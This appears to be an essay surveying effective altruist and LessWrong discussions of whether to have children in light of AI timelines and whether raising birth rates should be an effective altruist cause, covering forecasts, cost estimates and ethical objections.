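AI weakens MacAskill's argument from children's future contributions the most. A child born in 2027 would finish university in about 2049. The 2024 discussion began with a tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who asked when the last human who would ever be employable at intellectual labour was born, and suggested 2016 or 2020. If he is roughly right, a baby born now will contribute little through work, and altruists can't expect their children to make up for forgone donations by doing unusual good.

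But this only removes a reason to have a child, without giving anyone a reason not to. One commenter compared the worry to the possibility that a child will have an intellectual disability, and said parents who would love the child anyway are ready to have a child. A parent elsewhere on the site doesn't expect their daughter ever to have a job, but thinks she has a very satisfying life in more than half of the futures that seem possible, partly because she has no job. Another participant would leave a child's expected impact out of the decision, because it seems wrong to them to make personal happiness serve impact.

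The heads of AI companies are optimistic about having children now. In Business Insider's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts*, OpenAI's Sam Altman says that our children will never be smarter than an AI in raw IQ, and that he isn't worried about them growing up with it. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, calls it "a great time to have a kid". Their optimism is weak evidence that the children will be safe, because they have an obvious interest in expressing it.

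Wise is less sure what to prepare for. She compares raising children for college and a career to training blacksmiths in 1750, when factories were coming. But a parent who stopped teaching the trade then would have acted too early, because factories took a long time to replace it. Wise's children still go to an ordinary school, though she now takes them travelling more, even when they miss lessons.

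### How soon do forecasters expect it?

People in these discussions disagreed widely about when superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would arrive. In the 2024 discussion, one participant expected it within five years and another expected it to take at least thirty. Jurkovic wrote that he probably wouldn't get to raise a family. A commenter called Nina replied that he had a better than 90 per cent chance of doing so in a relatively normal way if he wanted to. She later explained that she put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at only 1 per cent. Their disagreement came mostly from their different forecasts for AI.

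Forecast timelines have shortened sharply since then. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave even odds that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029.

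By November the whole group thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large acceleration by November.

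Other forecasters have also changed their estimates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that many people remain sceptical.

To estimate how likely their child is to die, parents who accept the AI Futures Project's dates also need the chance that superintelligence, once built, kills everyone. Nina put this at 5 per cent over a century. Jurkovic put the chance of doom at two-thirds and the chance of superintelligence in his lifetime at 85 per cent, which together imply nearly 80 per cent. If superintelligence were about to arrive, and any deaths came when the child was 10, Nina's figure would give the child an expected lifespan of about 76 years and Jurkovic's about 25.

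### Can parents wait and see?

If so much will become clear by 2028, waiting a year or two looks sensible, and a couple aged 28 may lose little by it. For a woman of 38, though, a two-year delay could mean never having a biological child. One participant in the 2024 discussion asked what to do when waiting isn't an option. Another warned that people have less control than they tend to think over whether they have children and how many, partly because they may have biological problems they don't know about. A parent asked the distressed LessWrong user how they would feel if they gave up having children and the catastrophe never came.

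Forecasts can also change. During 2025, one AI forecaster's median date for AI that outperforms top experts moved from 2031 to 2035, but in 2026 forecasts of such dates became earlier again. A couple who wait for experts to agree before deciding could easily run out of time to have a child.

Some people hope to become parents after superintelligence arrives, when they could offer a child a safer and healthier world, but they would have to survive its arrival first. Jurkovic has considered raising a family in a simulation of today's world, but thinks that life there would feel less real and that putting conscious children in a worse world than the one outside would be wrong.

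Waiting to have a child is useful only if what a couple learns about AI in the meantime could change their decision. An AI safety researcher might reasonably postpone a baby until after a critical two years. But couples whose work has nothing to do with AI, and who agree with Wise that ten good years of life are worth having, would go ahead even if the forecasts got worse, so they have little to gain by waiting unless they fear an outcome worse than death.

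## Should raising birth rates be an effective altruist cause?

In 2022 Malcolm and Simone Collins, who run the charity Pronatalist.org, argued in an EA Forum post that effective altruists should treat falling birth rates as a cause area. They expected South Korea to fall to 0.7 births per woman. At that rate, 100 Koreans would have 35 children, about 12 grandchildren and about 4 great-grandchildren. The Collinses worried most about debts and pensions that governments took on when they expected growth. If a city spends half its budget on these and its tax revenue falls by 30 per cent, it has 60 per cent less to spend on everything else. Their example was Detroit, which owed $18 billion when it went bankrupt, half of it for workers' benefits, including pensions and health care.

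Detroit shrank because its industry collapsed and people left, as the Collinses acknowledge. A country with few births shrinks more slowly and has decades to change its pension rules, though older voters may block the changes.

Spears and Geruso, in *After the Spike* (2025), make a broader case for stopping the decline. They argue that people benefit from one another's ideas, which any number of people can use at once. For example, doctors in Colombia developed "kangaroo mother care" for underweight newborns in 1978, which now saves babies in India. A smaller population would have fewer such ideas, so its members would be poorer on average.

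The philosopher Richard Chappell recommended the book to everyone on the EA Forum. He quoted its estimate that 120 billion people have been born so far and that, on the present path, fewer than 150 billion ever will be. About four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. Chappell thinks low fertility may be the most likely way for humanity to die out. He adds that counting births understates how much of human life is left, because so many people in the past died as infants.

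### A billion people or trillions

MacAskill worries about stagnation, but he considers raising birth rates a far lower priority than preventing extinction. He said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that a really good fertility programme might add about a billion people, while extinction would mean the loss of trillions upon trillions of future lives. If the future holds 10 trillion lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point saves a billion of them in expectation.

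This comparison assumes that the programme adds people only once. If it made every later generation 10 per cent larger, it would be as good as raising humanity's chance of survival from 50 to 55 per cent, because the expected number of future lives is the chance of survival times the number of lives if humanity survives. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, an EA Forum post, describes a challenge of this kind by Alexandrie and Eden. They point out that the usual case for putting extinction first assumes that the population recovers fully from any lesser catastrophe, and that saving lives is the cheapest way to raise the long-run population.

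Much depends on whether extra births now would have a lasting effect. A detailed assessment on the forum in November 2022 concluded that they probably wouldn't. According to the assessment, people will more likely than not create digital minds within a thousand years, after which the number of biological births would hardly matter. Even without digital minds, one group with high fertility could repopulate the world if enough of its children stayed in the group.

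The assessment also found that the effect on economic growth was modest. US income per person grew by about 2 per cent a year over 60 years, and population growth accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of that. Putting more people into research contributed more than twice as much, and only about 1 per cent of Americans work in research, so there is plenty of room for more. The assessment judged that extra births would do some good, but orders of magnitude less than work on the movement's top causes. Its argument about digital minds is, by its own account, very speculative, but the point about growth doesn't depend on it.

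### Does a larger population only speed things up?

Kevin Kuruc, an economist who worked on the research for *After the Spike*, has a more surprising objection. Kuruc (2023), in *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, starts from a standard model in which people produce ideas and ideas get harder to find. The level of technology, *A*, is then

*A* = (*αβP* + *A*₀^*β*)^(1/*β*)

where *P* is the total number of years people have lived since the starting date, *A*₀ is the technology they started with, *α* is how productive people are at finding ideas, and *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The date matters only through *P*. If lives are equally long, the 150-billionth person has the same technology whether they are born in 150 years or in 300. A larger population reaches each invention sooner, but it also reaches each person sooner, so nobody gets a better life.

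In the forum's 2025 debate on depopulation, Kuruc added the assumption that humanity will invent something that kills everyone once 200 billion people have lived. About 120 billion have been born already, which leaves 80 billion. Humanity would then last another 800 years at 100 million births a year, or 400 years at 200 million. The same number of people would live either way, and they would live equally well.

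The result is different if the danger comes from outside humanity. If an asteroid will kill everyone in 300 years, 100 million births a year produce 30 billion more lives and 200 million produce 60 billion. In the simple version of the model, the expected value of adding a person is the probability that extinction has an outside cause times the wellbeing of the last person to live. Effective altruists who think the main dangers are engineered pandemics and AI therefore have the least reason to want more births soon.

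Others in the debate replied that there may be no such fatal technology, that people might learn to handle it safely, and that its arrival depends on more than how many people have lived. Kuruc wasn't confident in the assumption either, and still leaned towards thinking depopulation was bad.

His example is also much weaker as a defence of permanent decline. On the path in *After the Spike*, humanity dies out before 150 billion births instead of reaching 200 billion, so at least 50 billion people who could have lived safely are never born. In the model, there is little reason to hurry, but a population that never recovers is still a great loss.

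### Is there time to wait?

In the debate, forum members voted on how far they agreed that depopulation is bad. Their votes are hard to interpret because, as one member noted, strong disagreement could mean either that a smaller population would be good or that it would hardly matter.

Several people thought the problem could wait. In 2022 the United Nations projected that the world population would peak at 10.4 billion in the 2080s, and even under pessimistic forecasts it would not fall back to its 1960 level until well after 2100. If the decline became serious, people could respond by having more children.

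Spears and Geruso reply that lifetime births have fallen below 1.9 per woman in 26 countries and have not returned above replacement in any of them. A forum user added that low fertility may sustain itself, since a country with few parents has few voters who want family housing or help with childcare. Groups with many children might still reverse the trend, but their birth rates are falling too. Chappell admits that this possible reversal is the weakest point in the claim about extinction.

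Chappell also disagrees with the book about how much would be lost by waiting. In *Review (#2/2) of After the Spike* (2025), he considers its argument that a later recovery in birth rates would leave the population permanently smaller, perhaps by billions. He sees no reason why a recovery would have to stop exactly at replacement. If birth rates rose above that level, the population could grow back, and the loss from waiting would be the lives missed in the meantime rather than a share of every future generation.

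AI is a stronger reason to wait. If it can do most research and other work by the time today's babies grow up, the shortage of workers and ideas will matter much less. When a commenter told the Collinses that AI would make population decline irrelevant, they answered that people could say this about almost any problem, including climate change. Chappell likewise didn't want to risk civilisation on that happening. But if AI progress stalls, there will still be decades before the world's population peaks.

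### Would fewer people help the climate or animals?

Spears and Geruso argue that a smaller population, which many people welcome for the sake of the climate, would come too late to help. Countries need to reach net-zero emissions within a few decades, and the population will still be growing for most of that time. After that, another billion people would add nothing to emissions. The philosopher Hilary Greaves also thinks it "far from obvious" that a smaller population would reduce cumulative emissions, and considers the possibility that having fewer people alive at any one time just spreads people out over a longer period.

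A critic in the debate objected that families drive more and buy more as soon as they have a baby, and cited Swedish research in which households with children emitted 25 per cent more. Kuruc replied that a baby doesn't make the whole economy produce more, so other people probably buy a little less. Either way, the effect on emissions before 2050 is small.

Farmed animals are a more serious problem for pronatalists. A person in a rich country accounts for an estimated 20 land animals a year, or about 1,460 over a 73-year life, many of them raised in very poor conditions. The 2022 assessment replied that factory farming will probably end within a couple of centuries, while the benefits of a larger population are supposed to last much longer. But the same assessment had just argued that those benefits probably won't last. If that is right, the harm to animals may well be larger than the benefits.

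Some effective altruists reply that people also take over wild land, which prevents the births of enormous numbers of insects and fish. If most of those animals would have had bad lives, more people could be good for animals overall. But nobody knows whether insects suffer, or whether an additional person reduces their numbers, since many people support rewilding. One new father found it odd to think that this might be the main value of his baby, and noted that having children would be an incredibly inefficient way to reduce insect numbers.

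### How much weight do new lives get?

Spears and Geruso ask readers to imagine that half the people they love had never existed. They argue that we wouldn't miss them, but that we are right to be glad they exist. One critic answered that, by the same reasoning, he should be sad not to have twice as many friends. He also pointed out that doubling the population would raise the number of people with depression from 280 million to 560 million. Someone who thinks preventing misery matters much more than creating happiness could oppose a larger population even if most people in it were happy.

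On a person-affecting view, the happy lives that low birth rates prevent are no loss. People who hold this view can still worry about pensioners with too few workers to support them, and one forum user who rejected any duty to create people thought this was reason enough to avoid depopulation. But governments can also deal with that problem without more births, through later retirement, immigration or automation.

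### What does an extra birth cost?

One forum post compared the cost of an extra birth through subsidies, about $300,000 by Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate, with $3,100 to save a life with bed nets. On those figures, the money for one birth would save about 97 lives, or about 55 at GiveWell's more recent estimate of $5,500 per life. A commenter on *Fertility Roundup 6* thought that for $200,000 to $300,000 the state could pay for the whole process itself, including donor eggs and sperm, surrogacy and 18 years of foster care.

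Subsidies cost so much because most of the money goes to parents who would have had the baby anyway. In Flint, Michigan, the Rx Kids programme pays families $7,500 per baby. Hartley and Jaros found that births in 2024 were about 7.5 per cent above the average of the previous three years. So for every 100 babies who would have been born anyway, the programme pays for 107.5. That comes to about $806,000 for 7.5 extra births, or roughly $107,000 each. The response was surprisingly quick, since parents conceived most of the babies born in 2024 before the programme began. Some couples may also have had a baby sooner without having more children overall, which would make each extra birth more expensive.

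The most optimistic figure is about $17,000 per additional birth, which Mowshowitz calls "insanely cheap" in *Fertility Rate Roundup #1*. He bases it on Australia, which raised its payment from $3,000 to $4,000 per child in 2004 and saw births rise by about 6 per cent over the next four years. The figure assumes that the payment caused the whole rise, and if it caused only half, the cost per additional birth doubles. Even at $17,000, the same money spent on bed nets would save three lives.

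Governments have more reason than charities to pay people to have children. The money still benefits the parents who receive it, and the child will grow up to pay taxes. Chappell cites Robin Hanson's calculation that America's debts and promised benefits come to between $300,000 and $730,000 per citizen, so the government could spend that much on an additional taxpayer and break even. Chappell notes that the government would probably break even only if it didn't promise the new citizen the same benefits.

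A charity might do better by changing a policy than by paying parents. The same forum post used the example of American car-seat rules, which prevent an estimated 8,000 births a year, partly because three child seats don't fit in the back of many cars. At $3,100 per birth, changing the rules would be worth about $25 million a year. A $5 million campaign with a one-in-ten chance of changing them five years early would produce 4,000 births in expectation, at $1,250 each.

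That is more cost-effective than bed nets, but only if creating a life is as good as saving one, and the post's author doubted that most people believe this. The estimate also doesn't count any children who would die in crashes under looser rules. It shows that a cheap opportunity could exist, but a few such opportunities wouldn't bring a country's birth rate back to replacement level.

### Why are people having fewer children?

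American births fell from 69.5 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in 2007 to 54.4 in 2023, according to Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *The Economics of Falling Birth Rates* (2025). Spears and Geruso found no sign that births fell further in the states where housing and childcare costs rose most, though many people blame those costs for the decline. The two suspect that opportunity cost matters more. Work, travel and entertainment have all improved, so parents give up more than they used to. Chappell doubts that enough couples would choose to have a baby even if they could get one by pressing a button.

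Among American households with incomes above about $200,000, however, fertility rises with income. One forum author concluded that economic growth will eventually raise birth rates, because people who feel rich enough will work less and have more children. But rich households differ from others in many ways, so this pattern is weak evidence that wealth itself leads people to have more children. Lotteries are a better test because they pick winners at random. In one set of results, men who won had more children afterward, but women who won didn't.

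The Collinses also blamed falling sperm counts. Another forum author found that most of the decline in Western birth rates had happened by the early 1970s, when sperm counts were still high.

None of this points to an easy remedy. A country with 1.6 births per woman needs about 31 per cent more to reach replacement, roughly four times the increase in Flint. The Collinses put more faith in culture. They calculated that a family with eight children in every generation would have more descendants after eleven generations than there are people alive, and the arithmetic is right, since eight to the eleventh power is about 8.6 billion. But if half the children in each generation left the family's way of life, the eleventh generation would have about 4 million people still following it. If 80 per cent left, the rate the Collinses quote for one strict Christian movement, it would have about 176.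 The Collinses expect later generations to be more loyal, because the people who leave have fewer children.

### Is anybody funding it?

Governments already spend heavily on trying to raise birth rates. South Korea has spent more than $210 billion over a decade, a little over 1 per cent of its national income, and its fertility rate remains far below replacement level.

There seems to be much less activity within effective altruism. When a forum user asked *Which Effective Altruism groups are addressing the issue of fertility rates?*, the only candidates were Pronatalist.org and a group called Stop Population Decline. Others denied that Pronatalist.org was an effective altruist group, because writing one unpopular forum post did not make it one.

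But it has received money from a funder close to the movement. A commenter on the Collinses' post noted a $482,000 grant in the second half of 2022 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly supports work on existential risk. The Forethought Foundation also supported a forum author's research into falling fertility. It is less clear whether the movement's largest funders support efforts to raise birth rates. Even if they don't, neglect is a weak argument for a cause when the known methods are this expensive.

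### Coercion and the far right

In the same thread, one person advised others not to engage with the question because of pronatalism's strong ties to the far right. The Collinses' post had already provoked a similar reaction. They argued that political attitudes are partly genetic, and that tolerant cultures with few children would be replaced by intolerant ones with many. A critic accused them of genetic determinism and ethnonationalism, and said that effective altruists should give equal weight to people everywhere. The Collinses replied that they wanted to preserve a variety of cultures and feared a future hostile to gay people.

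They had some evidence. Tom Vogl and Jeremy Freese estimated in 2020 that 54.8 million American adults opposed same-sex marriage in 2018, and that the number would have been 46.9 million if conservatives didn't have more children. But opposition had still fallen sharply since 2004, because so many people changed their minds. Birth rates are a poor guide to a society's future values when opinion can change that fast.

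The critic's point about equal weight is hard to answer. If every good life counts the same, an effective altruist should encourage births where it costs least, probably in poorer countries. Someone who mainly wants more children from one nation or culture needs a different argument.

Spears and Geruso want to stabilise the population through women's reproductive rights and individual choice. They spend half of their book trying to persuade liberals that this fits liberal values, according to the First Things review *Can Liberals Be Pronatalists?* Spears and Geruso also argue that coercion doesn't work. China's birth rate fell during the one-child policy, but so did those of Taiwan, Thailand and South Korea, which had no such policy. Restrictions on reproductive health care can even discourage births. In Texas, for example, they may deter couples with a high risk of miscarriage from trying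 for another baby. Chappell would rather see society thank parents as Americans thank veterans, without stigmatising anyone who chooses differently.

The remaining risk is that a campaign might persuade a government that low birth rates are an emergency but have no control over how it responds. Romania, for example, responded to low birth rates by banning abortion.
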